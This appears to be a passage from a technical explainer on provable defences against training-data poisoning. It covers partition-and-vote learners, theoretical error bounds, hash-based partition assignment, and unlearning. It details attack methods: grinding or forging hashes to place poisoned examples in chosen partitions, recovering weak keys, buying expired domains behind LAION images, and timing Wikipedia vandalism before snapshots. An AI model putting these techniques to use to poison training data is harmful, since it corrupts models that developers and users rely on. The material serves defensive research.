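### Public and private randomness

Let r stand for all the learner's random choices. With private randomness, the attacker chooses the poison first and the learner then draws r. With public randomness, the attacker sees r before choosing. The two errors differ only in where the maximum comes:

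private error = average over the data of [the maximum, over all allowed poisonings, of the probability over r that the answer is wrong]

public error = average over the data and r of [1 if any allowed poisoning makes the answer wrong, otherwise 0]

Whether the randomness is public or private, the attacker knows the learning method and the whole training set. Suppose the learner picks one of two seeds at random, and one poisoned training set causes an error only with the first seed, while another does so only with the second. An attacker who can't see the seed succeeds half the time, while one who can see it always succeeds. For any learner, the error with public randomness is at least as high as with private randomness.

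### Twenty examples out of 10,000

Gao and colleagues construct one learner for each kind of randomness. Suppose the attacker can replace 25 of 10,000 training examples.

With private randomness, the learner trains a single model on only a small random sample of the data. The sample size is √(n/b), where n is the number of training examples and b is the poisoning budget. With n = 10,000 and b = 25, the sample has 20 examples, and the probability that it contains any poison is at most 20 × 25/10,000, or 5 percent. If it contains none, the model is the same as it would have been without the attack. So if models trained on 20 clean examples are wrong 10 percent of the time, the attacker can raise the error to at most 15 percent.

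A larger sample would give a more accurate model but would be more likely to include poison. With a sample of 100, that chance could be as high as 22 percent.

This method depends entirely on secrecy. If the attacker knows which 20 examples the learner will draw, the budget of 25 is enough to write the model's entire training set. Repeated draws also weaken the protection. If the poison stays in the data and the defender retrains 20 times on a new sample each time, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one model trains on poison.

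With public randomness, the learner uses all the data. It splits the training set into √(n × b) partitions, here 500 partitions of 20 examples, trains a base model on each, and takes a majority vote. Even an attacker who knows the full split can reach at most 25 of the 500 base models, or 5 percent.

The attacker can now corrupt 5 percent of the votes, instead of having a 5 percent chance of corrupting the only model. To win a two-class vote, the attacker needs at least 250 wrong votes but can corrupt only 25, so at least 225 models, or 45 percent, must be wrong without any poison. If the base models are wrong 10 percent of the time on average, this can happen on at most 10/45, or 22 percent, of test inputs. The actual figure is usually lower because the models make different mistakes.

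These figures are for partitions made of consecutive blocks. The keyed-hash version described earlier, which protects against attackers who can reorder the file, needs four times as many partitions. With 10,000 examples, that leaves an average of five per partition, so the proof is useful only for much larger training sets.

The vote's disadvantage is that the final classifier may not belong to the original class. A majority vote of 500 straight lines can produce a jagged boundary that no single line matches. Such a classifier is harder to interpret and slower to run. Learning theorists call it improper, while the single model trained on 20 examples is proper.

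Certified bagging trains many models on random samples of the data, and their vote provides a certificate for every prediction. A single model trained on one random sample provides no certificate, because its answer doesn't show what models trained on other samples would have answered.

### When the attacker controls a fixed share of the data

Both constructions require the poisoned share to shrink as the training set grows. If the attacker's budget is √n examples, the attacker controls 1 percent of a training set of 10,000 but only 0.1 percent of a training set of a million. The share of base models the attacker can affect falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent.

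Gao and colleagues prove that if the attacker always controls a fixed share of the training data, however small, every learner that would be accurate without an attack fails on some data sources. Their example has two horizontal circles in three-dimensional space, one directly above the other. Points on the upper circle are labeled +1 and points on the lower circle are labeled −1. The hypotheses are planes through the midpoint between the circles.

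To attack a point on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane then fits all the data perfectly, so the training set could equally be a clean one in which the tilted plane is the truth. A learner good enough to learn the tilted plane from that clean set therefore gets the target wrong when the set is poisoned.

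The attacker can do the same for any other point, so the error under attack approaches 100 percent. The attack doesn't use the learner's random choices, so hiding them doesn't help.

However, the attack only defeats learners precise enough to pick up a pattern in a tiny share of the data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by limiting that precision. Its learner also splits the data and takes a vote, but each partition has about 1/(7η) examples, however large the training set is. If η is 0.25 percent, each partition has about 57 examples, so a training set of 10,000 is split into 175 partitions and a training set of a million into 17,500.

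More data therefore never brings the error down to zero, but the attacker can't drive it up to 100 percent either. In the realisable setting, it is at most 42 × d × η. The proof has three steps:

1. The poison reaches at most a sixth of the base models.
2. For the vote to be wrong, more than a sixth of the models must therefore be wrong without any poison. The share of test inputs for which this happens is at most six times the average error of a base model.
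3. A known learning algorithm has an error of at most 7 × d × η when it trains on a partition of this size. Multiplying by six gives 42 × d × η.

Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They construct a data source with one very common input and d − 1 rare ones, each of which makes up η/2 of the data. The rare inputs' labels are independent, so the learner can learn each label only from examples of that input. At least half the time, the attacker has the budget to relabel every training example of the rare input under attack, which leaves the learner with no reliable information about its label.

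This limit applies even with private randomness, and the learner that achieves 42 × d × η uses no randomness. In the realisable setting, secrecy can therefore improve the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. The proven constants, 42 and 1/32, differ by a factor of more than 1,300, so the theory doesn't rule out practical gains like the eightfold one calculated earlier for a secret split.

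For flat boundaries, Hanneke and colleagues can also turn the vote back into a single classifier from the original class by choosing a boundary that agrees with the vote wherever the majority is large enough. This raises the error bound to 20 × d³ × η.

### Guessing a poisoned coin

Often no hypothesis labels every example correctly, because two people may label the same email differently. Agnostic learning doesn't assume that such a hypothesis exists. In the simplest agnostic problem, every input is identical and the label is the result of tossing a possibly biased coin. The learner sees n tosses as its training set and has to predict one more. The attacker sees that final toss and alters some of the training tosses to make the prediction wrong.

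Suppose the coin is fair, there are 10,000 tosses and the attacker can alter 100, so η is 1 percent. The learner predicts whichever side came up more often. If the final toss is heads, the attacker changes 100 heads to tails. The training set usually had fewer than 5,100 heads, so this usually gives tails the majority, and the learner is wrong about 98 percent of the time. Without the attack, it would be wrong half the time, which is the best anyone can do with a fair coin.

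Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has this weakness for some coin:

1. If all the training tosses are tails, the learner must predict tails, and if they are all heads, it must predict heads. Otherwise it would fail on a coin that always lands the same way.
2. As the coin's bias towards heads increases from 0 to 100 percent, the probability that the learner predicts heads changes smoothly from 0 to 1. For some bias, it is exactly one half.
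3. With that coin, a mathematical result about random sequences shows that the attacker can almost always reverse the prediction. This takes only about √n changes, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

DPA with a fixed hash function is deterministic, so the result applies to it. The result is consistent with DPA's certificates, which are small when the votes are nearly tied. Deterministic learners can still be useful. Hanneke and colleagues also construct one whose error is at most a constant times the best hypothesis's error, plus a constant times d × η. That guarantee is reasonable when the best hypothesis is nearly perfect, but not when it is wrong 30 or 40 percent of the time.

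### How a random answer helps

Hanneke and colleagues left open whether randomness could remove this weakness. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can. The lowest possible excess error is of order √(d × η), up to logarithmic factors.

For the coin, the learner can draw a random sample of about 1/η tosses, here 100, and predict the side that comes up more often in it. Suppose the training set has 5,000 heads, so the learner predicts heads half the time. After the attacker changes 100 heads to tails, 49 percent of the tosses are heads. The learner still predicts heads about 42 percent of the time, because the number of heads in a sample of 100 typically varies by about five, while the attack removes only one on average. The attack raises the error from 50 to 58 percent, compared with 98 percent for the deterministic learner.

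A rough calculation suggests that a secret hash key would not protect a partition vote in the same way, because the vote averages out the randomness that protects a single sample. Suppose a secret key spreads the 10,000 tosses over 100 partitions. After the attack, each base model is trained on about 100 tosses and votes for heads about 42 percent of the time. In a vote among 100 such models, tails wins about 95 percent of the time.

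No learner can do much better than √η on the coin. Suppose η is 1 percent and the coin's chance of heads is between 40 and 60 percent. A good learner must usually predict tails at 40 percent and heads at 60 percent. If its probability of predicting heads rises from 10 to 90 percent over this range, it must rise by at least eight points within some two-point interval of the coin's chance of heads. The attacker chooses a coin in the middle of that interval. Altering about 1 percent of the tosses makes the data look as if they came from a coin at either end of the interval, so the attacker can shift the prediction in whichever direction is wrong.

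With d coins, each has only 1/d of the training tosses, but the attacker can use the whole budget on the coin that the learner has to predict. The poisoned share of that coin's tosses is then d × η, which leads to the rate of √(d × η). More data doesn't remove this limit. Chornomaz and colleagues show that for every learner there is a single data source on which the excess error is this high at infinitely many training-set sizes.

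For general classes, they replace sampling with a weighted random choice. The learner picks each hypothesis with a probability proportional to e^(−t × training error), which favours more accurate hypotheses, more strongly when t is larger. Poisoning a share η of the data changes any hypothesis's training error by at most η, and its probability by a factor of at most e^(2tη). With 100 hypotheses, η at 0.01 percent and the recommended t, no probability changes by more than about 4 percent of its value. Differential privacy, a method for limiting what a model reveals about any one person's data, uses the same mechanism.

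If the hypothesis class is infinite, the learner first uses a random sample to choose a finite set of hypotheses that represents the class well. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no poison.

### Matching private randomness in public

The coin learner that uses 100 random tosses needs secrecy, since an attacker who knows which tosses it will draw can alter all of them. But Chornomaz and colleagues prove that every learner with private randomness can be converted into one whose error with public randomness is no higher. For a problem with two classes, such as heads and tails, the new learner works as follows:

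1. It calculates the probability that the private learner would predict heads, given the training set and the test input.
2. It draws one random number, r, between 0 and 1.
3. It predicts heads if r is no greater than that probability, and tails otherwise.

Return to the training set with 5,000 heads. By altering 100 tosses, the attacker can move the private learner's probability of predicting heads to anywhere between about 42 and 58 percent. Now suppose the attacker sees r:

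- If r is 0.42 or less, the new learner predicts heads whatever the attacker does.
- If r is above 0.58, it predicts tails whatever the attacker does.
- If r is in between, the attacker can choose the prediction.

If the final toss is heads, the attacker wants the learner to predict tails and succeeds whenever r is above 0.42, which is 58 percent of the time, the same as the private learner's error. Seeing r gives the attacker no advantage because, for every value of r, the best poisoning is the one that makes heads least likely. Linking the predictions for all possible training sets through a single r is called a coupling. By contrast, when the learner draws 100 tosses, the best tosses to alter depend on which ones it draws.

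The conversion has drawbacks. The resulting classifier may lie outside the original class, as with a majority vote. The conversion also requires the private learner's probabilities. A formula gives them for a coin, but for a neural network the defender would probably have to train many models to estimate them.

### Why a fixed seed is not the deterministic case

Once r is known, the new learner is deterministic, and every deterministic learner fails on some coin. The proof still holds because the attacker has to choose the coin before r is drawn.

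With r at 0.3, the learner predicts heads if at least about 47 percent of the training tosses are heads. With r at 0.6, the cut-off is about 51 percent. If a coin lands heads 47 percent of the time, an attacker who alters 1 percent of the tosses can usually change the prediction in the first case but cannot in the second. Every value of r leaves some coins vulnerable, but no coin is vulnerable for most values of r.

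If a defender publishes a seed and keeps using it for years, an attacker may be able to look for inputs on which that seed gives poor results. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the data source and the test input don't depend on the seed.

### How far the results apply

These are worst-case rates, and the proven constants are too large for most practical calculations. In the agnostic setting, the explicit upper bound on the excess error is 36 × √(dη) × log(e/(dη)), which is below 100 percent only if d × η is less than about four millionths. Even with a VC dimension of 1, this means fewer than about four poisoned examples per million.

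The bounds are even less informative for large neural networks. If a network can fit any labelling of its training set, its VC dimension is at least n, so d × η is at least as large as the number of poisoned examples. Both upper bounds are then far above 100 percent, so they can't show whether a particular network is easy or hard to poison.

Some data can also be much easier to protect than the worst case. Gao and colleagues study flat boundaries through the centre of a sphere, with the data spread evenly over its surface. With 10,000 dimensions, a single classifier can, without voting or randomness, certify 99 percent of its predictions as correct when the attacker replaces 0.002 percent of a sufficiently large training set. The tolerated share stays fixed as the training set grows. But on almost all inputs, an attacker who can flip 20 percent of the labels can fool any accurate learner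 that outputs a single flat boundary.

The theory also assumes that the test input comes from the same source as the clean training data, so it doesn't cover backdoor attacks. The guarantee is an average over test inputs, and a particular input may be much more vulnerable.

The theorem about public randomness shows only that some other learner would do as well with its randomness public, so it doesn't mean that a defender can safely publish the key of an existing system. Where Gao and colleagues use a keyed hash, their proof treats it as an ideal random function that assigns each example to a partition independently. A real hash function may have patterns that an attacker can exploit.

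## What happens when the hash function is weak or broken?

DPA's certificate still holds with a weak hash function, because it requires only that each example's partition be determined by that example alone. But a weak hash can let an attacker choose which partition each poisoned example enters. In the earlier vote of 30 to 20 with a dose of ten, an attacker who can do this and knows the votes needs 60 poisoned examples instead of about 360.

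### The sum of the pixels

An attacker can easily change the pixel sum that Levine and Feizi used as the hash in their image experiments. Suppose k is 50 and a poisoned image has a pixel sum of 390,017, which puts it in partition 17. Raising 25 pixel values by one level each makes the sum 390,042 and moves the image to partition 42. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, so nobody would notice the difference, and it should hardly affect what a model learns from the image.

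With 50 partitions, the attacker needs at most 25 such steps, because they can darken pixels as well as brighten them. With 1,200 partitions, they need at most 600 steps, which is fewer than one for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit.

The traffic-sign experiments left even more room for manipulation. Levine and Feizi resized every photograph to 48 × 48 pixels for training but computed the sum from the original, so that the certificate would apply to the original files. They resized with bilinear interpolation, which in its simplest form computes each new pixel from four old ones. It therefore uses at most 9,216 of the 62,500 pixels in the largest originals, which were 250 × 250. An attacker could change the unused pixels to adjust the sum, and the base model would still train on the same image.

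The pixel sum can also split clean data unevenly. Levine and Feizi recommend a hash whose range is much larger than the number of partitions. If a hash had only 100 possible values and there were 60 partitions, partitions 0 to 39 would each correspond to two hash values and the rest to one, so some partitions would get about twice as much data as others. The sum for a CIFAR-10 image can be anything from 0 to 783,360, which is a large enough range to avoid this. But if the images are scanned pages in which every pixel is either black (0) or white (255), every sum is a multiple of 255. With 50 partitions, only ten would receive any images, and with 51, every image would go to partition 0.

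### Grinding an unkeyed hash

SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, looks like an obvious improvement. Changing one pixel scrambles its whole 256-bit output, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output, a property called collision resistance. But the defender keeps only the remainder after division by k, and matching a remainder is easy. The attacker can use trial and error, known as grinding:

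1. Prepare a poisoned example.
2. Hash it and work out its partition.
3. If it is the wrong partition, change something irrelevant, such as one pixel by one level or a space at the end of a text, and try again.

*Hash Grinding on Ordering*, a page of the Cardano blockchain's security guidance for programmers, warns against the same weakness. It advises them never to let a hash of user-influenced data determine a placement that matters for security.

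Each trial succeeds with probability 1/k, so the attacker needs k trials on average. For a 99 percent chance of success, the attacker needs 228 trials when k = 50 and 4,603 when k = 1,000. An ordinary computer can run that many trials in a fraction of a second. A typical CIFAR-10 image has about 6,000 variants that differ from it by one level in one pixel value, so the attacker rarely has to make a larger change.

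Attackers can save effort by not choosing the partition in advance. If the hash is public, they can privately create the 360 examples from the earlier vote, compute which partition each would go to, and submit only the 60 that would land in useful partitions.

Sometimes the attacker can't alter the hashed data but can choose among many possible changes. In the graph defence described earlier, a link's partition depends on the trusted features of its two nodes. The Cora-ML network has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, so with 800 partitions, each partition has nearly 5,000 possible links. An attacker who wants to add a link in a particular partition can look up one that falls there.

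### Why MD5 is no worse than SHA-256 here

MD5 is broken in that researchers can construct two different files with the same hash. This barely helps a poisoner, because any two examples already have a 1 in 50 chance of landing in the same partition when there are 50, and a few dozen trials can make them share a chosen one. Replacing MD5 with SHA-256 in Anisetti and colleagues' random forests would therefore not have made the remainders any harder to control.

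Chakraborty, Saia and Young (2024) argue in *Defending Hash Tables from Subterfuge with Depth Charge* that a stronger hash function isn't enough to protect data storage either, because attackers can find suitable inputs by trial and error.

Making the hash slow doesn't help much either. Suppose the defender uses a function that takes a second per example, as some password-hashing functions do. Hashing 50,000 training examples then takes almost 14 hours on one processor, but the attacker needs to hash only about 360 candidates, which takes six minutes.

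### What a secret key adds

Grinding works because the attacker can check each attempt. *On (not) using "cryptographic hashes" for hash table keys* explains that no public function can prevent this, however strong, because a function's output is unpredictable only to someone who lacks information the defender has. A secret key can serve as that information.

The defender needs the hash to be a pseudorandom function. Without the key, nobody can distinguish its outputs from random numbers, even after seeing the outputs for inputs they chose. An attacker can still make thousands of variants of a poisoned example but cannot tell which will land in the partition they are targeting.

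Much of the evidence on how keyed hashes fail comes from hash tables, which programs commonly use to store data. A hash table puts each item in the slot numbered by the item's hash modulo the number of slots, the same arithmetic that assigns examples to partitions. An attacker who sends many items to one slot forces the program to search a long list every time it looks there, which can make a web server extremely slow. Programmers therefore added random keys, often called seeds, but researchers found several ways around them.

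### Collisions that work for every key

A random key, or seed, doesn't protect against an attack that works for every key. *Hash-flooding DoS reloaded* (djb, Aumasson and Boßlet, 2012) presents such attacks on two fast hash functions, MurmurHash and Google's CityHash64. The attacks use large sets of inputs that all have the same hash, whatever the seed.

MurmurHash reads its input in small blocks, and the seed only sets its starting state. An attacker can make certain changes to one block and cancel their effect exactly by changing the next block, whatever the state was. This gives two versions of the pair of blocks that lead to the same hash, whatever the seed. With ten such pairs, the attacker can combine the versions into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs that all collide. CityHash64 mixes in the seed only after hashing the whole input, so two inputs that collide without a seed collide with every seed.

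A poisoner could use the MurmurHash attack to make 16 near-copies of one image that always land in the same partition. They couldn't predict which partition, but the near-copies would give them the same advantage as the exact copies discussed earlier. Deleting exact copies wouldn't stop this attack because the images differ slightly. Numbering the copies, as Gao and colleagues do, wouldn't spread them across partitions.

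A defender could make a similar mistake by computing SHA-256 modulo 50 and then secretly shuffling the 50 partition numbers. The attacker can still alter ten examples until they all have remainder 17, which puts them all in the same partition. Examples with different remainders still go to different partitions. The shuffle therefore hides only the votes, and the attacker needs about 99 examples.

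### Keys that the attacker can work out

With other keyed hashes, an attacker who learns where a few examples went can work out the key, or enough of it. One hash proposed for hash tables multiplies each part of the input by a secret number and adds up the results. For images, this would be a sum of pixel values with secret weights.

The earlier toy image has pixel values 12, 200, 31 and 94. If the secret weights are 7, 13, 21 and 3, the weighted sum is 3,617, so with 50 partitions the image goes to partition 17. Suppose the attacker discovers that lowering the first pixel by three and raising the third by one leaves the image in the same partition. The two changes cancel because 3 × 7 = 1 × 21. This is true for every image, so after one such discovery the attacker can alter any image without moving it to another partition.

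If the attacker can see partition numbers, they need even less. They raise the first pixel by one, see the image move from partition 17 to 24, and conclude that the pixel's weight is 7 modulo 50. Raising that pixel by 25 levels instead adds 175 to the sum and moves the image from partition 17 to 42. Because 7 and 50 have no common factor, changing this one pixel can move the image to any partition.

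*SipHash* (Aumasson and Bernstein, 2012) describes how this attack works on a hash table whose slots are hidden. Looking up an item takes slightly longer when its slot is already occupied, so the attacker can detect collisions by timing. Finding a collision takes about as many guesses as there are slots. With a moderate number of collisions, the attacker can solve a system of equations for all the secret multipliers, modulo the number of slots.

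In *Hash Pile Ups*, Tobin and Malone found an even quicker attack on linear hashes that work with individual bits, including one that network cards use to distribute traffic among processors. Suppose there are 16 slots and the attacker controls 64 bits of the input. The attacker flips one bit at a time and notes which flips lead to the same slot. Two such flips have the same effect on the hash, so making both leaves the input in its original slot. After 64 tests, the attacker can combine these pairs to produce at least 2⁴⁸ different inputs that all go to one slot.

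Mixing the key in well doesn't help if the key is too short. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Tobin and Malone eliminate wrong seeds by using pairs of inputs known to collide. With 50 partitions, a wrong seed has a 1 in 50 chance of putting a given pair in the same partition, so six known pairs leave, on average, fewer than one wrong seed. The attacker can then compute every assignment and grind as if there were no key.

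A long key can have the same weakness if the defender doesn't choose it at random. If the key is a time in the past year, measured in seconds, there are only about 32 million possibilities, and five known pairs are enough to identify it. Seeds such as 0 and 42, which are common in machine-learning code, are even easier to guess. In the Linux kernel documentation page *SipHash*, Donenfeld tells programmers to always generate keys with a cryptographically secure source of random numbers.

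Python's hash function used a random 128-bit key in two versions released in April 2012, but Aumasson and Bernstein recovered the key from just two hash outputs. The function mixed in half of the key at the start and the other half at the end. Combining two outputs cancels the second half. The attacker can then find the first half one bit at a time, because the lowest bits of the output depend only on the lowest bits of the input and the key.

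This attack uses complete 64-bit outputs. A partition number between 0 and 49 contains less than six bits of information, so an attacker who sees only partition numbers would need at least 23 of them to determine the whole key.

### SipHash

Aumasson and Bernstein designed SipHash to withstand these attacks. Its 128-bit key sets the starting values of four 64-bit numbers. The function then mixes in the input in eight-byte blocks. It scrambles these numbers twice for each block and four more times at the end, using additions, rotations and bitwise XORs. An attacker guessing the key would have to test about 2¹²⁷ possibilities on average.

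SipHash's designers also looked for input changes whose effects an attacker could predict without the key, as in the attack on MurmurHash. The best one they found had an estimated probability of only 2⁻¹⁵⁹ of behaving as predicted over four rounds of scrambling. They called their own analysis preliminary, and nobody has proved that SipHash is a pseudorandom function.

The goal was to keep an attacker from predicting the slot of a new input, even if they see the slot of every input they submit. Such an attacker could still submit examples and record which ones landed in the partition they wanted. With 50 partitions, they would need about 50 submissions to get each example into a chosen partition. With a public hash, the attacker would run those 50 trials privately.

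SipHash isn't collision-resistant, because its output has only 64 bits and somebody with the key could find two inputs with the same output after about 2³² trials. Such collisions don't matter for splitting data, since every partition already holds many examples. The hash does need to prevent an attacker without the key from choosing which examples end up together.

SipHash is fast enough that speed is no reason to use a weaker hash function. On a desktop processor from 2011, it took about two cycles per byte on long inputs. At that rate, hashing all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes less than a tenth of a second. According to Bernstein and colleagues, Perl 5, Ruby and Rust had adopted SipHash by the end of 2012. The Linux kernel has its own implementation, which Donenfeld recommends as a replacement for several older hash functions.

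### Why limits on partition size don't help

Another way to defend a hash table is to prevent any slot from becoming too full. Chakraborty and colleagues make each insertion more difficult as the list in that slot grows, for example by requiring the sender to solve a harder computational puzzle. An attacker who wants a very long list then has to do far more work than one who adds a few items. Cardano suggests capping the number of items.

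Neither method would work well against poisoning. An attack on a hash table needs thousands of items in one slot, but a poisoner might add only ten examples to each targeted partition. If 50,000 clean examples are spread over 50 partitions, each partition has about 1,000, and that number typically varies by about 30 by chance. Ten extra examples would be impossible to notice from the partition sizes.

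### Comparing the rules

| Assignment rule | Can the attacker choose the partition? | Does the certificate still hold? | Are clean partitions balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel sum | Yes, by simple arithmetic | Yes | Usually, but not for some data, such as black-and-white scans |
| Unkeyed cryptographic hash | Yes, after about k trials per example | Yes | Yes, apart from chance and exact copies |
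| Weak keyed hash | Yes, after working out the key. Some hashes also let the attacker keep examples together without knowing where they go | Yes | Usually |
| Strong keyed hash with a secret random key | No | Yes | Yes, apart from chance and exact copies |

For the keyed hashes, the certificate holds only if the key does not depend on the training data, so the defender should draw the key at random. Deriving the key from a hash of the whole dataset would prevent anyone from knowing it until the data are complete, but inserting one example would then change the key. That would send about 98 percent of the examples to different partitions, and the certificate would no longer apply.

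### Where collision resistance does matter

Hashes can also protect training data by showing whether a file has changed. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and users have to download the images themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that an image may change after it is listed but before a user downloads it. They found that some images were on domains whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy those domains and put different images at the same addresses.

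An attacker could have spent 60 dollars to take control of 0.01 percent of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. That is about 40,000 images, far more than any certificate described so far could cover.

Carlini and colleagues propose publishing the SHA-256 hash of each image along with its address. The download program hashes each file and discards the file if its hash differs from the published one. The attacker has to match all 256 bits instead of a remainder, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ trials rather than 50. The hash also has to be public and unkeyed, because every user must be able to repeat the check.

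MD5 would be a bad choice for checking that a downloaded image is the original. An attacker who supplied the original image could prepare a harmless version and a poisoned version with the same MD5 hash, wait until the harmless one is in the dataset, and then swap in the poisoned one. SHA-256 prevents this because nobody knows a practical way to find a collision. An attacker who buys an expired domain has to match the hash of somebody else's image, which isn't practical even with MD5.

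Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied. By the May 2024 revision of their paper, six datasets had added SHA-256 hashes: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular download program for such datasets, an option to check the hashes.

Publishing hashes protects users only if they check them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, included hashes. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one per dataset that checked the hashes. The PubFig script required users to run the check as a separate step.

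The check also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. CC3M had 3.3 million images in 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard more than 60 percent of the images still available. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that for some datasets about half the images no longer match after a year.

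A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more images. But attackers can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashing wouldn't meaningfully prevent the attack.

A hash check also can't detect poison that was there when the maintainer computed the hash. Many developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and these snapshots copied articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a snapshot would reach a given article. An attacker could vandalise the article just before that time, and the snapshot would preserve the false text even if an editor removed it minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English articles this way if nothing else, such as a limit on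 edits, had stopped them.

Carlini and colleagues propose making the order in which Wikipedia copies its articles unpredictable, much as a secret key does for partitions. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours and editors took 2.5 hours to remove vandalism, about 90 percent of articles would be safe from a malicious edit made at a random time. The researchers warn that the protection would be weaker if attackers used many accounts to keep restoring their edits.

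## Can the assignment be kept secret?

Like the random draws in certified bagging, a key has to stay secret only while an attacker can still change the training data. If the defender draws the key after storing the data, the attacker can't have aimed poisoned examples at particular parts of the split. In the earlier vote of 30 to 20 with a dose of ten, the attacker needs about 360 poisoned examples, even if the defender publishes the key the next day.

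The defender has to store the actual files, not just a list of web addresses, because the images behind a fixed list can change, as Carlini and colleagues showed. If the defender publishes the key and then downloads the images, an attacker who controls some of the addresses can tailor each image to a chosen partition. Drawing the key late also helps when an attacker vandalises Wikipedia just before a snapshot. The false text still gets into the training data, but the attacker can't choose its partition.

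Some defenders may want to fix the key before collecting the data, for instance to prove that they didn't try several keys and keep the one with the best results. Cardano recommends commit-reveal schemes for this kind of problem. The defender publishes a hash of the key, collects the data and then reveals the key, so that anyone can check it against the hash. But someone could steal the key during collection.

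### Retraining with the same key

Many systems keep collecting data after release. Suppose a spam filter retrains every month and its key leaks in January. If the defender uses the same key in February, the attacker can work out the partition of every new email before sending it. An attacker who also knows the votes needs 60 poisoned emails instead of 360.

An attacker who learns the key needs even fewer new emails if poison from an earlier failed attack is still in the training data. Suppose the attacker inserted 300 emails in January without knowing the key. On average, these change only 2.5 of the six votes the attacker needs. Once they have the key, they can see where the 300 landed and add emails to the leading partitions that are closest to ten poisoned emails. About five more emails are enough, by the same Poisson calculation as before.

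### How the assignment can leak

An attacker can learn the assignment most simply by getting the key, through an employee, a backup or a copy of the training code. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that when several machines share a secret hash function, an attacker needs to break into only one of them. A defender can reduce this risk by doing all the hashing on one machine, since the machines that train the base models each need only their own partition.

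The key's source can also be compromised. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) notes that machine-learning systems usually get their random numbers from software or cloud services that someone else controls. It demonstrates an attack on randomised smoothing, a method that uses random noise to certify predictions against small changes to the test input. The attack was hidden in the random-number generator, and the tests NIST recommends for such generators did not detect it. An attacker who controls the generator could also make a defender's key predictable.

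Side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing, may reveal the assignment. If a defender updates the ensemble after every new example, the attacker may be able to tell which model file changed and therefore which partition the example joined. With a strong keyed hash, this doesn't reveal where the next example will go. But if the service also accepts deletion requests, the attacker can submit 360 examples, see which partitions they join and withdraw the 300 or so that didn't help. The attacker still has to submit all 360, but only about 60 poisoned examples remain for a filter to find.

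Published predictions can reveal the vote counts. PATE, a privacy method, trains models on separate partitions and adds random noise to the vote counts before announcing the winner. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (2022) shows that an attacker can send PATE the same query many times and reconstruct the counts from how often each class wins. DPA adds no noise, so repeating a query only returns the same answer. Even with PATE, the attacker learns only how close a vote is, which helps in choosing an easy target but not in choosing which partitions to poison.

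### Deletion from models trained on shards

The closest tested case of a leaking assignment comes from research on deletion. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people ask a company to erase their data, but a model may have memorised it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA, the method whose ensembles Zhang and colleagues attacked. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

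1. **Sharded.** The company divides the data at random into disjoint partitions, or shards.
2. **Isolated.** It trains one model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. **Sliced.** It feeds each model its shard in slices and saves a copy of the model before adding each slice.
4. **Aggregated.** The models vote on each prediction.

To delete an example, the company returns to the copy of the model it saved before adding that example's slice and retrains only that model from there. Apart from the slices, the design is much the same as DPA, although Bourtoule and colleagues did not intend it as a defence against poisoning. After a deletion, the models are guaranteed to follow the same probability distribution as if the company had drawn a new random split and retrained everything without the deleted example.

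*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that this guarantee can fail if people look at the published models before deciding what to delete. This can happen without an attacker. For instance, people may delete their data because researchers have shown that a model exposes it.

The proof uses a simple model that memorises its training examples, giving the correct label for any example it has seen and a dummy answer for everything else. Suppose there are 300 different examples, each with two copies, and three shards. For about 200 examples, the copies land in different shards, so two of the three models give the correct label and the majority vote is right. For the other 100 or so, both copies land in the same shard, so two models give the dummy answer and outvote the one that gives the correct label.

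An attacker who sees only the ensemble's answers can delete every example it gets right, leaving only examples it gets wrong. If the company instead retrained from scratch, a new random split would separate about two-thirds of the remaining pairs, and the ensemble would get those right. The guarantee fails even though no model has kept any deleted data, because the attacker chose what to delete using answers that depend on the hidden split.

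Gupta and colleagues also attacked neural networks, this time with every model in the ensemble public. Networks tend to be overconfident about images they have trained on, so the attacker guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident in the image's correct label. The attacker then targeted half of the shards and deleted the images that seemed to belong to them. Under full retraining, the models for the targeted shards would be less accurate than the others in half of the trials.

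| Dataset, with six shards | Correct guesses of the shard (chance: 16.7%) | Trials in which the targeted models were less accurate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 89.0–95.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.8% | 81.9–89.9% |
| MNIST | 20.1% | 84.9–92.2% |

On MNIST, the guesses were only slightly better than chance, but over thousands of deletions that was enough to make a clear difference.

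### Hiding the split with differential privacy

Gupta and colleagues use differential privacy to protect the random choices that form the shards, rather than people's data. The published predictions must be almost equally likely whichever examples a given shard drew. Deletion requests based on those predictions are then almost independent of the split, so a slightly weaker form of the deletion guarantee holds.

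This requires two changes to SISA. Each shard draws its examples independently, so an example may be in several shards or in none. The ensemble also adds randomness to its votes. Every answer still reveals a little about the split, so after a certain number of answers the company has to draw new shards and retrain everything. If each answer has a privacy cost of ε′ and the total may not exceed ε, that number is:

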